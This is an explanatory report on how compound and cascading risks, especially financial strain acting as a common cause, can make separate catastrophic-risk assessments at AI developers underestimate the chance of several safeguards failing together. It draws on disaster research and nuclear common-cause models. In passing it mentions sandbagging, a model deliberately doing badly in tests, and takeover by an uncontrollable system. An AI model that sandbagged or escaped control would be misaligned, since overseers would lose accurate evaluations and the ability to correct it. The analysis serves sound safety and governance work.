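# Compound and cascading catastrophic risks at AI developers

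## What compound and cascading risks are, and how AI developers assess risk now

In risk management, a compound risk arises when two or more hazards or failures coincide or share a driver, so their combined effect differs from what separate assessments show. A cascading risk is a chain of failures in which one causes the next or makes it more likely. Disaster researchers developed both ideas to study earthquakes, floods and power cuts. The ideas also matter for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models, because the companies that build it mostly assess catastrophic dangers one at a time. They use separate sets of tests for biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control.

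A hypothetical AI developer has enough cash for about nine months. In April it freezes hiring and cuts the team that tests models before release from twelve people to seven. Its next model is due in June, and early results suggest it will be much more useful than the last one for breaking into computer networks. The cut and the new model each look tolerable separately, because seven people can handle the current model and the release plan for the new one assumes a full round of testing. But both happen in the same quarter, so seven people have to test a model that would have kept twelve busy, and the cash shortage that led to the cut also makes everyone unwilling to delay the release. The finance department records the cut as a saving and the safety team records the model as a cyber risk, but nobody records the connection between them.

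### The terms, with examples from inside a company

*Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) reviews risk assessment methods from other safety-critical industries for companies that aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or outperform people at a wide range of mental work. It defines risk as the possibility that an undesired event will occur. By catastrophic risks, the paper "loosely" means risks of widespread and significant harm, such as several million deaths, severe disruption of the global political order, or human extinction. A standard example at an AI company is a model that could help a small group make and spread a pathogen. The definition specifies how severe the harm must be but allows for any origin, including the model itself or a company's budget decision.

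A safeguard is any measure meant to prevent, detect or limit harm, such as testing a model before release, monitoring how customers use it, or keeping a team on call for incidents. Most of the important interactions between risks at a developer happen through its safeguards.

Suppose that thieves copy a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) in the same week that a software fault disables the monitoring of the company's own systems. This is a coincidental compound risk, because neither event caused the other and the company could have handled either alone. Failures probably coincide more often because of a common cause, which is one condition that raises the chance of several failures at the same time. For example, a hiring freeze can leave testing, security and incident response all short of people because they share a budget, even though none of these teams weakened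 the others.

In a cascade, the failures act on one another. Overstretched testers miss a flaw, the released product damages a customer's systems, and an intruder goes unnoticed during the month the incident team spends on the damage. If the last step in a chain contributes to the first, the company has a feedback loop. For example, an incident drives customers away, revenue falls, the company cuts its safety budget, and another incident becomes more likely. Loops are hard to assess. *Advancing Systemic Risk Assessment for Complex, Interdependent Systems*, a research agenda on systemic risk, lists them among the things that blur cause and effect, along with delays and responses out of proportion to the shock.

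These distinctions affect which safeguards work. A company can break a cascade at one link, for instance with a reserve team that takes over when the first is busy. But a reserve team does little against a common cause, such as a hiring freeze that leaves both teams without staff.

Financial strain and competitive pressure can both act as common causes, but they are different conditions. Financial strain occurs when cash, debts or investor demands press a company to cut costs or bring revenue forward. Competitive pressure is the push to keep up with rivals, and it can be as strong at a rich company as at a poor one. Koessler and Schuett name competition that leads companies to cut corners on safety as a particularly important source of risk. This supports a concern about pressure in general, but it is not evidence about companies that run short of money in particular.

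### Disaster and climate research as the source of the vocabulary

The usual reference for compound and cascading risks is *Understanding Compound, Interconnected, Interacting, and Cascading Risks* (Pescaroli and Alexander, 2018). Pescaroli and Alexander wrote it for people who carry out the Sendai Framework, the United Nations agreement on reducing disaster risk, and they worried that researchers were using the four terms loosely and duplicating one another's work. *What are cascading disasters?* (Alexander and Pescaroli, 2019) summarises the definitions. Compound risks involve extreme events, or their underlying drivers, that interact or simply happen at the same time, such as an earthquake during a spell of extreme cold. Interacting risks belong to the physical environment, as when an earthquake sets off landslides. Interconnected risks link nature and technology, as when flooding from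 Hurricane Harvey caused fires and explosions at industrial sites in Texas in 2017. Cascading risks disrupt critical infrastructure and the organisations closely tied to it.

Their main example is the disaster in northeast Japan in March 2011. The earthquake itself killed about 100 people. The tsunami it caused killed at least 19,360, and the radiation released from the Fukushima Dai'ichi power plant may take half a century to clean up. An assessment of earthquake damage alone would have covered about 0.5% of the deaths.

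Of the four terms, "compound" and "cascading" are the most useful for describing risks at an AI company, but both need broader definitions. "Compound" extends beyond weather to any hazards or failures that coincide or share a driver, and "cascading" can describe a chain of failures that doesn't involve infrastructure such as a power grid or a hospital. Another idea from the same literature needs less adjustment. Alexander and Pescaroli credit Kenneth Hewitt and his colleagues, writing in the 1980s, with reversing the older model of disaster by treating the hazard as only the trigger and vulnerability as the root cause. On that view, a model's dangerous capability is the hazard and the condition of the company around it is the vulnerability. Developers put most of their measurement effort into dangerous capabilities.

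Climate researchers have sorted compound events more finely. *A typology of compound weather and climate events* (Zscheischler, Martius and colleagues, 2020) proposes four types, with soft boundaries because some events fit more than one. The weather examples below come from *A typology of compound climate and weather events* (Zscheischler, Martius and colleagues, 2020), a set of conference slides on the same scheme.

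| Type | Weather example | Invented counterpart at an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Preconditioned: an earlier condition worsens a hazard's impact | A warm spring brings leaves out early, then a late frost damages them | Cuts thin out the testing team, then a more dangerous model arrives |
| Multivariate: several drivers or hazards lead to one impact | Heavy rain upriver meets a storm surge at the coast | Thieves copy a model while a fault has silenced the monitoring |
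| Temporally compounding: hazards come in succession | Hurricanes Katia, Irma and Jose in 2017 | Three incidents in a month wear out one response team |
| Spatially compounding: hazards in connected places add up | El Niño brings maize failures in North America, South Africa and Brazil together | One faulty filter lets misuse through in every product that relies on it |

The developer that cut its testers in April is a preconditioned case. The matching example in the slides is the northeastern United States in 2010, where an unusually warm spring brought the trees into leaf early and a freeze from 9 to 11 May then stripped some of them bare. The temperatures on those three days would not explain the damage without the warm weeks before.

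*Toward a framework for systemic multi-hazard and multi-risk assessment and management* distinguishes triggering, where one hazard sets off another, from amplification, where one hazard changes the conditions for another. Financial strain at an AI company would mostly amplify other hazards. For example, a lack of cash can make the company more likely to miss a model's dangers, even though it does not create them. Amplifiers are easier to leave off a list of hazards because they don't visibly start anything.

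AI companies can borrow categories from disaster research with some confidence, but not frequencies. Bahmani (2026), in *How hazard-related disruptions become system-wide crises*, reviewed 43 cascading disasters between 1980 and 2025 and found that severity depended less on the length of the chain than on which critical functions failed. Monitoring and control was one of the areas where failures clustered, and connected systems often had no backup. This fits the idea that weakened safeguards matter more than long, elaborate chains of events, but the evidence is weak. The review is a preprint, one person screened the studies, and she included only events in which a cascade had occurred, so the cases cannot show how often a first failure doesn't spread. Natural hazards also have long records and are unaffected by written assessments, whereas managers change their behavior in response to them.

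The AI industry, like most people who assess risk, uses single-risk analysis, which means assessing each risk by itself with the others held fixed or ignored. *Toward a framework for systemic multi-hazard and multi-risk assessment and management* describes current approaches in disaster management as still focused on single hazards.

### How developers assess risk

Most organisations that manage risk formally work from ISO 31000, the International Organization for Standardization's general standard for risk management. Its 2018 edition, as Koessler and Schuett explain, divides risk assessment into three stages: identification, analysis and evaluation. The organisation then uses the results to decide on treatment, which is what it does about the risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) follows the same order but adds a planning step at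 the start, in which the organisation sets the scope of the exercise and decides how much risk it will accept.

For a cyber risk, the stages are roughly as follows. In identification, staff ask what could go wrong and from what source, such as a model that finds software flaws, an attacker with access to it, or a filter that fails. They enter the results in a risk register, which lists each risk with its likelihood, severity, safeguards and owner. In analysis, they estimate how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. In evaluation, they compare that estimate with the limit chosen in the planning step, and either accept the risk or add safeguards until they can accept it.

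Older industries often set numerical limits on risk. Ziosi and colleagues cite the American aviation rule that failures which would prevent a safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable and one below one in a million as broadly acceptable. AI developers have no comparable figures. Their safety frameworks, which are published policies that tie dangerous capabilities to required safeguards, mostly use capability thresholds. A company picks a domain, describes a dangerous level of ability in it, tests each new model against that level, and applies stronger safeguards if the model reaches it. The domains in the frameworks that Ziosi and colleagues examined include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the automation of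 AI research. Some developers also test for tendencies such as sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly in a test.

A capability threshold is therefore only a proxy for risk, because testing a model's capabilities doesn't measure how many people would try to misuse it or whether the safeguards would work when needed. Ziosi and colleagues point out that standards require organisations to consider how well controls operate and whether they might fail, but that evidence on this is severely limited for frontier AI because many of the controls are new. British hospitals must keep generators and eleven days of diesel, yet the disaster researchers Alexander and Pescaroli report that few of the generators are adequately tested and many are poorly maintained. A risk register that lists a generator as a safeguard would be correct, but it would be little help in judging whether the generator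 would work in a power cut.

The general process can cover the state of the company. Planning includes the organisation's "internal context", and Ziosi and colleagues count organisational features, such as unclear decision-making authority, among the possible sources of risk. A developer could therefore include its cash position and still follow the standard. But companies have applied the process narrowly, focusing on model capabilities, and Ziosi and colleagues criticise them for paying less systematic attention to how and where people use the model.

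Many developers also judge a model by its marginal risk, meaning how much it changes the risk compared with a baseline such as a rival's model or the company's own previous one. (This differs from "marginal probability" in statistics, which is the chance of one event regardless of others.) Ziosi and colleagues, drawing on earlier work, warn that if the baseline rises with every release, each increase can look small while the total risk grows. A series of separate comparisons does not establish whether all the risks taken together are tolerable. Someone would have to judge that in a further step, known as aggregate risk acceptance.

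### The case for one domain at a time

Assessing risks one at a time is tractable, an advantage that critics of single-risk analysis tend to pass over quickly. A biologist can design a test of whether a model helps with a pathogen, and a security engineer can design one for network intrusion, without either having to understand the other's field or the company's accounts. Interactions are far more numerous than single risks. A register with ten entries contains 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, most of which will be of no interest.

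Outside evaluators can also repeat a cyber evaluation to check whether a model reaches the stated level. There is no comparable test yet for the claim that a tight budget and a capable model are dangerous together. A threshold written down in advance is also harder to argue away the week before a launch than a broad judgement about all the risks at once.

Each risk also has an owner. For example, one person is responsible for the cyber threshold and has to explain if nobody ran the tests. A risk that lies between the finance department and the safety team may have no owner, which helps explain the gap and is a reason to assign ownership clearly.

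One could also argue that the separate assessments are not yet reliable enough to combine. Ziosi and colleagues report that evaluation results can shift with small changes in a prompt's wording, and that testers may give a model fewer attempts or poorer tools than its later users will have. Combining two unreliable estimates produces an even less reliable one. On this view, a developer with limited staff should first make its biological and cyber tests reliable. That order seems right for elaborate quantitative methods, but it is a less convincing reason not to check before a release whether the testing team is at full strength, since that check requires no modeling.

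### Where the doubts lie

In setting out the scope of their review, Koessler and Schuett caution that catastrophic risks may be intertwined with other risks, so "assessing them in isolation may not provide the full picture". They do not try to show how much isolated assessment would miss. The concern led them to give priority to techniques that can deal with complex interactions between events, including causal mapping, in which people draw the causes and consequences of a problem and the links between them.

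The matter was still unsettled three years later, when Ziosi and colleagues asked how developers identifying sources of risk can account for "complex interactions, non-linear dynamics and unknown risks", which existing techniques capture poorly. They class this as a point where frontier AI strains established risk management, not as a failure by companies to apply a known method. Koessler and Schuett were more optimistic and thought that some of the standard tools could help. The two papers may be about different difficulties. Ziosi and colleagues have in mind general-purpose systems whose behaviour in use is hard to predict, and the tools may well fall short for those. The link between a smaller testing team and a missed flaw, however, is an ordinary organisational one, and other industries have mapped such links for decades. Neither paper estimates how much a shared cause raises the chance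 of a joint failure above what separate assessments imply.

Interactions inside a developer also differ from a slower process with similar names. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive risks from accumulative ones. A decisive risk is an abrupt catastrophe, such as a takeover by an uncontrollable system. An accumulative risk builds up through many smaller harms, such as manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption, which weaken a society's ability to recover until a further shock causes a collapse. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) describes similar risks, which "accumulate, interact and amplify one another" across tools, organisations and social networks.

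In those accounts, society weakens over years, and no single body can stop it. A developer's safeguards may weaken together within a single quarter, but this happens inside one company with one budget, and a board or chief executive can reverse the decision that caused it. The two processes can overlap, because a developer whose safeguards fail may cause one more of the small harms Kasirzadeh describes or, in the worst case, release a system that causes a decisive one.

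## Why separate assessments can miss the joint risk

The probability that two events both happen is the probability of the first multiplied by the probability of the second once the first has happened:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

For any two events, the probability that both happen is P(A) × P(B | A), where P(B | A) is the probability of B given A. This simplifies to P(A) × P(B) only if the events are independent, meaning that B is equally likely whether or not A happens, as with rolls of two dice. Failures by a testing team and a monitoring team probably aren't independent if both teams draw on the same budget.

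Separate assessments of risks A and B estimate P(A) and P(B), but not P(B given A), the probability of B if A occurs. Anyone who wants the joint probability has to estimate P(B given A) separately, perhaps with Bayesian networks or copulas (two ways of modelling dependence), or assume a value for it. Multiplying P(A) by P(B) assumes that P(B given A) equals P(B), even though it introduces no new number. If A and B each have a probability of 0.056, their joint probability could be anywhere from 0, if they never coincide, to 0.056, if they always do. Independence gives 0.0031, near the bottom of that range.

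*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) reports that attempts to quantify AI risks tend to overlook how the probabilities depend on one another.

### A fictional developer with three safeguards

A fictional AI developer has three safeguards: testing before release, monitoring of how customers use the model, and incident response. One serious problem arises each year, and a safeguard fails if it doesn't stop that problem. The company has a 0.2 probability of being under financial strain in any given year. Each safeguard fails with probability 0.02 in a normal year and 0.20 in a strained one. Within each type of year, the safeguards fail independently, so in a strained year monitoring fails with probability 0.20 whether or not testing has failed. These numbers were chosen to keep the arithmetic simple and are not estimates for any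 real company.

The marginal probability that testing fails is an average over the two states:

0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.056

Monitoring and incident response have the same figure. To find the probability that testing and monitoring both fail, multiply within each state first and then average:

0.8 × 0.02² + 0.2 × 0.20² = 0.00032 + 0.008 = 0.00832

An assessor who knew only the two safeguards' separate failure probabilities and assumed independence would estimate the probability that both fail as 0.056² = 0.00314. The true figure is 2.7 times higher. For all three safeguards, the true figure is 0.8 × 0.02³ + 0.2 × 0.20³ = 0.00161, or about once in 620 years, while assuming independence gives 0.056³ = 0.000176, or about once in 5,700 years.

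| Safeguards that all fail | True probability | Assuming independence | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.056 | 0.056 | 1 |
| Two | 0.00832 | 0.00314 | 2.7 |
| Three | 0.00161 | 0.000176 | 9.1 |
| Four, if the company added another like the rest | 0.00032 | 0.0000098 | 33 |

The error grows with the number of layers because each failure makes it more likely that the company is under strain. The probability of strain is 0.2 before anything goes wrong and rises to 0.71 once testing has failed, since most testing failures happen in strained years. The chance that monitoring fails too is therefore 0.149 rather than 0.056. After two failures, the probability of strain is 0.96, and incident response fails with a probability of 0.19. An assessor who assumes independence uses 0.056 at every step, so each safeguard after the second multiplies the error by about 3.5.

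This matters most for companies that rely on defence in depth, where several imperfect safeguards together are supposed to make a disaster very unlikely. Adding incident response to testing and monitoring would make a complete failure 18 times less likely if the safeguards failed independently, but it makes one only about five times less likely in the fictional company. The third layer is still worth having, and it lowers the yearly probability of a complete failure by 0.0067, more than the 0.0030 that independence implies. But the remaining probability is nine times what a manager who assumed independence would expect, and that manager might decide too early that the company has enough safeguards.

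Dependence also changes which improvements are worth making. If the company halves the failure rate of all three safeguards in normal years, from 0.02 to 0.01, the probability that all three fail barely changes, because strained years account for more than 99% of it. Halving the chance of strain, without improving any safeguard, lowers that probability from 0.0016 to 0.0008. Ring-fencing, which protects a team's budget from cuts elsewhere, also targets the risk in strained years. An evaluator who inspects the safeguards in an ordinary year would see them when they are least likely to fail together.

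The size of the error depends heavily on how much worse the safeguards become under strain, and the tenfold increase in failure rate used here is an assumption. If strain only doubled the failure rate, to 0.04, the true probability of three failures would be 1.4 times the independent figure, a difference that hardly matters given how rough any such estimate is. With a fivefold increase, it would be 4.4 times the independent figure. Nobody can determine by arithmetic which of these increases is closest to that at a real developer. The model also leaves out cascades, which would raise the joint probability further.

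### When two harms together cost more than their sum

A risk register can be wrong about how often failures coincide and also about how bad the result would be when they do.

Take two entries: thieves copy the model's weights, and the monitoring of the company's own systems breaks down. Each has a 5% chance of happening in a year and costs 10 if it happens alone (in millions of dollars, say). If both happen, the thieves have weeks to use the model before anyone notices, and the cost is 1,000. These numbers are also invented. Anyone who adds up the register gets an expected loss of

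0.05 × 10 + 0.05 × 10 = 1.0

If the two events are independent, the chance of both is 0.0025 and the chance of exactly one is 0.095. The expected loss is then 0.095 × 10 + 0.0025 × 1,000 = 3.45. The register's figure is too low by a factor of more than three, even without a common cause.

Now suppose that a shared cause, such as a hiring freeze in the security department, raises the joint probability to 2% while leaving each marginal probability at 5%. The chance of exactly one event falls to 6%, and the expected loss is 0.06 × 10 + 0.02 × 1,000 = 20.6. About 97% of that loss comes from both events occurring together, a combination which the register does not list.

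The expected loss is 1.0 + 980q, where q is the probability that both events occur. Each event has a 5% probability, so q can be anywhere from 0 to 5%, and the expected loss anywhere from 1 to 50. The register's figure is right only if the two events never occur together.

Correlation raises the expected loss only when the two events do more damage together than the sum of their separate losses. If the joint loss were 20, exactly that sum, the expected loss would be 1.0 whatever the correlation, because every extra joint event would replace two single ones. Correlation would still make bad years worse and good years more common, which would matter to a lender. A company can therefore reasonably list many small, additive losses one by one. This works poorly for catastrophic risks, because safeguards exist to keep failures small, and the loss jumps when a failure occurs and its safeguard fails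 too.

### Common-cause failure and the beta factor

Nuclear engineers met the same problem in backup equipment. A reactor may have two or three pumps for one job, so that cooling continues if one breaks down. Multiplying the pumps' failure probabilities gives a very small probability that they all fail, but one faulty part or one bad instruction can disable all of them. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Procedures for conducting common cause failure analysis in probabilistic safety assessment* (1992) defines these common-cause failures as "multiple failures of components from shared root causes". It notes that most risk assessments completed shortly before then had found that such failures contributed significantly to the frequency of core damage.

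In one of the IAEA's examples, a conditioning event makes a component more likely to fail, and a trigger event sets off the failure. Maintenance staff leave a pump's control cabinet badly sealed, and the pump later stops when a steam leak makes the room humid. For several pumps to stop together, staff must have left all their cabinets badly sealed, and the humidity must reach all of them. An error in the written maintenance procedure could leave every cabinet badly sealed, since every crew would repeat it. A slip by one mechanic usually affects one pump, unless the same mechanic services several within a short time. At the fictional developer, financial strain is a conditioning event because it doesn't disable any of the three safeguards by itself but makes all of them more likely to fail when a problem arises.

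The beta-factor model is a simple way to put a number on shared failures. It splits a component's total failure probability, Q, into an independent part and a shared part:

Q = (1 − β)Q + βQ

Here β (beta) is the fraction of the component's failure probability that comes from causes which disable the whole group. With two components, the probability that both fail is approximately

((1 − β)Q)² + βQ

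The first term covers independent failures that coincide, and the second covers failures from a common cause. Squaring a small Q makes the first term tiny, so even when β is small, the second term can account for most of the total.

The IAEA suggests a β of 0.1 for a first screening and describes this value as presumably conservative. Measured values can be much lower. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives estimates based on American plant data from 2006 to 2020. For motor-driven pumps that fail to start, the shared fraction, which corresponds to β in a group of two, is 0.0107. This fraction varies with the cause of the failure and is 0.0152 for design faults, 0.0194 for human error and 0.0347 for environmental causes such as debris or heat. It also varies considerably between types of component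 and is much higher for strainers than for pumps.

The table applies some of these values to two pumps that each fail to start once in a hundred attempts, an invented figure.

| β | Where the value comes from | Probability that both pumps fail | Ratio to independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Assumption of independence | 0.00010 | 1 |
| 0.0107 | Ma and colleagues, all causes | 0.00020 | 2.0 |
| 0.0347 | Ma and colleagues, environmental causes | 0.00044 | 4.4 |
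| 0.1 | IAEA screening value | 0.00108 | 10.8 |

If only about 1% of a pump's failures have a shared cause, that is enough to double the chance of losing both.

For the fictional developer, a β of about 0.10 reproduces the 0.00832 probability that testing and monitoring fail together. Its safeguards are therefore about as closely coupled as the IAEA's cautious screening value implies, and roughly ten times as closely coupled as the pumps. This puts the developer's numbers at the pessimistic end of what nuclear engineers use for hardware.

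With three safeguards the same β gives 0.0059, nearly four times the true 0.0016. *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025), a handbook for analysts at the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), explains that the beta-factor model assumes a common cause disables every component in the group and ignores partial failures, such as two pumps out of three. Strain at the developer is milder, since each safeguard still works 80% of the time. American nuclear plants have mostly moved to models that count partial failures. AI developers have little data on shared failures, however, and the NRC still sees a use for the beta factor where such data are scarce or a simpler approach will do.

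The nuclear values don't carry over to AI developers. Engineers derive them mainly from groups of similar components, such as identical pumps in one system, and generally treat fully diverse equipment as free of common-cause failure. Testing, monitoring and incident response are diverse by that standard, because different people do different work with different tools, but they share money and management. Diverse equipment can also share failures. At the Sequoyah plant in Tennessee in 1998, packing failed on both the motor-driven and the turbine-driven pumps of one backup system. The NRC still advises its analysts not to model such cases explicitly, because the data are so limited that doing so would add more uncertainty than it is worth. It asks them to treat the possible underestimate of risk as an uncertainty instead.

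Ma and colleagues count 164 common-cause events at American nuclear plants in the five years from 1997 to 2001 and 13 in the four years from 2017 to 2020. The decline is good for safety, but it leaves less evidence for estimating the fractions, and an AI developer starts with far less. The IAEA's advice to model specific shared mechanisms directly, whenever possible, is therefore probably more useful to a developer than any value of β. Analysts at the Surry plant in Virginia found that steam could disable all three pumps of a backup system, two driven by motors and one by a turbine, and added that mechanism to their model as a separate term. A developer could likewise add a term for a budget that pays for three safeguards.

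### How a company can meet every threshold and still exceed its limit

Suppose the fictional developer's board will accept at most a 1-in-1,000 chance per year that a serious problem gets past all three safeguards. A risk manager calculates that if each safeguard fails no more than 6% of the time, all three will fail together with a probability of 0.06³ ≈ 0.0002, well below the board's limit. The manager therefore sets 6% as the limit for each team. All three teams correctly measure and report failure rates of 5.6%, so they pass. But the true chance that all three safeguards fail together is 1.6 in 1,000, well above what the board agreed to.

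Tightening the limit helps only if the manager knows how failures are divided between normal years and years under strain. If failure rates rise tenfold under strain, an average failure rate of 4.8% per safeguard would just meet the board's target. But a safeguard that never fails in normal years and fails 24% of the time under strain also averages 4.8%, and three such safeguards would all fail together with a probability of 2.8 in 1,000, which is above the target. A limit on averages can guarantee the target, however the failures depend on one another, only if it holds at least one safeguard to 0.1%, so that this safeguard meets the whole target by itself.

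A safety goal about single failures has a similar gap. Ziosi and colleagues quote a typical one, "no single failure shall cause loss of life". The developer appears to meet this goal because a problem has to get past three safeguards before it harms anyone, but a single budget decision can weaken all three.

The total risk can also exceed a tolerable level even when the individual risks don't interact. Suppose a company has five risk domains, sets a limit of 1% a year for a catastrophe in each, and estimates the risk in each at 0.9%. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 4.4% a year. A board might well accept each estimate and reject the total, but to do so it would need to have set a limit for the total.

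AI developers mostly use capability thresholds rather than limits on probability, but errors in judging joint risk can still affect those thresholds. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes capability thresholds from risk thresholds, which directly limit the likelihood and severity of harm. Because estimates of AI risk are still unreliable, it recommends that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds and the accompanying safeguards, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions. Someone therefore has to judge whether a model with a given level of capability and a given set of safeguards stays below the risk threshold. If they wrongly treat the safeguards as independent, the error carries over into the capability threshold, where it is harder to see.

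Koessler and colleagues also limit their paper to harm to society, excluding financial and other risks to the company itself. This scope is sensible for defining what a threshold should limit. But financial strain matters here as a cause of harm to other people, so an analyst who excludes it with the other business risks would miss the variable that links the three safeguards.

A company can avoid much of the problem by assessing its model as if it had no safeguards. If the model is too weak to help anyone make a pathogen even with every safeguard switched off, it doesn't matter whether the safeguards fail together. Separate capability tests work best in this case. Joint failure starts to matter once a model is capable enough to help and the case for releasing it depends on several safeguards working at once.

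### Where separate assessments overstate the risk

Dependence can also make a separate assessment too pessimistic. For the fictional developer, the true probability that at least one safeguard fails in a year is 0.145, but assuming independence gives 0.159. A common cause concentrates failures in the same years, which leaves more years with none. Assuming independence therefore overstates the risk where any one failure is enough to cause the harm, as with the five domains above, and understates it where all the safeguards must fail. An assessor has to know how failures combine to cause the harm before correcting for dependence.

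Some risks offset each other. A company short of cash may test badly, but it may also be unable to afford the training run that would have produced a dangerous model. Suppose one year in five is financially strained, and the developer trains such a model with probability 0.3 in a normal year and 0.1 in a strained one. Suppose also that testing fails with probability 0.02 in a normal year and 0.20 in a strained one. The overall probabilities are then 0.26 for a dangerous model and 0.056 for failed testing, and multiplying them gives 0.0146. The true probability of both in the same year is 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.0088. The separate assessments therefore overstate the joint risk by about two-thirds, even though testing is ten times as likely to fail in a strained year. It is unclear whether strain slows the development of dangerous models. A company might cut testing to protect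 the training run, and then the offset would disappear.

Analysts can easily double count when they add interactions to an existing risk register. For example, a register might give biological misuse, cyberattack and loss of control a probability of 2% each, with half of each figure coming from theft of the model's weights. If it is the same theft in all three entries and the other causes never coincide, the chance that at least one of the three happens is 4%, although the entries add up to 6%. An analyst who adds "theft of weights" as a new compound risk counts the theft a fourth time.

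According to the NRC, some of its nuclear plant models included the same emergency generators in several overlapping groups because analysts wanted to avoid underestimating common-cause failure. This can overstate the risk. Some models also applied the shared-failure fractions for one reactor to equipment spread across neighbouring reactors on the same site. Of the 341 common-cause events from 1989 to 2021 that the NRC reviewed, only about 10% involved similar components at different reactors. The NRC now tells analysts to multiply the fractions for such cases by 0.1 until better estimates exist. An AI developer could also overstate joint risk by assuming that a budget cut in one division weakens safeguards in another division as much as in its own.

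Sometimes a marginal estimate already includes the strained state. Suppose the developer calculates its 5.6% failure rate from a long record of good and bad years. An analyst who learns that strain makes failures ten times more likely might mistake 5.6% for the normal rate and use 56% for strained years. The estimate for three simultaneous failures would then be 0.035, about 22 times too high. If the record covers only good years, the measured rate is 2%, and cubing it gives 0.000008, about 200 times too low.

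## How financial strain weakens safety work: evidence from other industries

How much the joint risk exceeds the separate estimates depends on how much worse safeguards get when money is short. There is no data on this from AI companies yet. Economists have studied a similar effect in factories, mines and airlines, and accident investigators have traced how budget cuts affected particular crews and equipment. Most of this work suggests that firms with more debt or lower profits have more accidents, but the average effect is modest and some studies find the opposite.

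### From a cash shortfall to weaker safeguards

When a company has to find money because revenue has fallen, a loan is due or investors want a higher return, managers look for spending they can stop quickly without losing sales. A lender can sue over a missed interest payment, but probably nobody outside the company will notice a postponed inspection. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Debt linked to workplace injuries* quotes the finance researcher Malcolm Wardlaw as saying that companies with cash-flow problems often pay their lenders at the expense of "softer claims that are more difficult to value".

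A firm that is short of cash may turn down a safety project that would more than pay for itself, because it has to pay the cost now and the returns arrive slowly, as fewer stoppages and lawsuits. According to Cohn and Wardlaw's *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (2016), safety spending pays for maintenance, replacements for worn parts, training, supervision, and audits to check that people follow the rules. Serious accidents are so rare that a manager can hardly show which ones the money prevented. Companies don't generally track how much they spend on safety, so a cut may not show up as a safety cut.

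If head office asks every department to cut spending by 10%, maintenance puts off repairs and the training department cancels courses. Each manager can defend the decision by pointing to the other safeguards, without knowing that those are being weakened too. Experienced people leave, and the remaining staff cover their work by shortening tests or skipping second checks.

Cuts to safety work usually aren't followed by a disaster. Suppose a plant has a 1-in-1,000 chance of a disaster each year and a round of cuts triples it. The plant still has a 99.7% chance of avoiding a disaster over the next year, and about a 97% chance over ten years. The manager who made the cuts will almost certainly have a clean record, and a colleague who opposed them will look too cautious. The next round of cuts then starts from the reduced budget.

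Some cuts are harmless, because companies waste money on safety as they do on everything else. Cohn and Wardlaw also acknowledge an old argument in finance that debt pushes managers to run their companies more efficiently, which could reduce injuries. One would expect a year without a serious accident whether a cut was harmless or weakened safety, so the company's own record can't settle which is true.

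### Rasmussen's model of drift

The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen gave the best-known general account of this process in *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997). He described an organisation's everyday behaviour as moving within a space that has three boundaries: one beyond which costs are so high that the business fails, one beyond which the work is more than people can or will do, and one beyond which accidents happen.

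Managers look for savings to keep the organisation away from economic failure, and staff look for easier ways to do their jobs to keep their workload acceptable. Both pressures tend to move the organisation towards accidents, even if nobody involved wants less safety. According to the caption of Rasmussen's diagram, reproduced in Surfing Complexity's *Transgressing the boundaries* (2021), behaviour under strong pressures "will very likely migrate toward the boundary of acceptable performance". Financial strain increases the pressure to find savings. If the company also loses staff, the pressure to find easier ways of working increases too, because the people who remain have more to do.

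Managers can see from monthly budget reports how close they are to the financial boundary, and employees can tell from their own tiredness when they are near the workload boundary. But both may learn where the safety boundary is only by crossing it.

Defence in depth makes it harder to see financial pressure weakening safety. Rasmussen pointed out that when someone breaches one layer, the others still hold, so the breach has no visible effect. How much one team can safely relax its precautions therefore depends on what other teams have done, which it usually doesn't know. He expected layered defences to decay wherever pressure for cost-effectiveness dominated. Like the common-cause models from nuclear engineering, his explanation describes a weakness shared across layers, but it also gives a reason to expect that weakness to grow.

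Rasmussen wanted safety researchers to spend less effort cataloguing individual errors and more studying the pressures that shape behaviour. In his view, retraining a technician who skipped a check will achieve little if the workload that led to it stays the same.

One weakness of the model is that nobody can measure an organisation's distance from the third boundary, or say how much a 10% budget cut would shorten it. The model is also easy to apply after the fact, since accident investigators will nearly always find earlier small compromises. Companies that never have a serious accident probably make such compromises too. Regulators, insurers and unions push back against the drift, sometimes successfully. The model gives a plausible direction for the drift, but estimating its speed requires other evidence.

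### The judgment-proof problem

In Rasmussen's account, managers drift without meaning to. Economists separately argue that a company can knowingly spend too little on prevention because it couldn't pay for the disaster anyway. Lawyers call a defendant "judgment-proof" if it lacks the assets to compensate its victims in full. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, analysed the consequences of being judgment-proof in 1986.

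Suppose a company has assets of $100 million and a 1% chance of an accident that would do $1 billion of harm. For $3 million it can halve that chance. The precaution prevents $5 million of expected harm, so society would want the company to buy it. But the company can lose at most what it owns, so the precaution saves its owners only about 0.005 × $100 million, or $0.5 million. They would be better off not buying it. A company with assets of $2 billion would have to pay for all the harm, so it would gain a net $2 million by taking the precaution.

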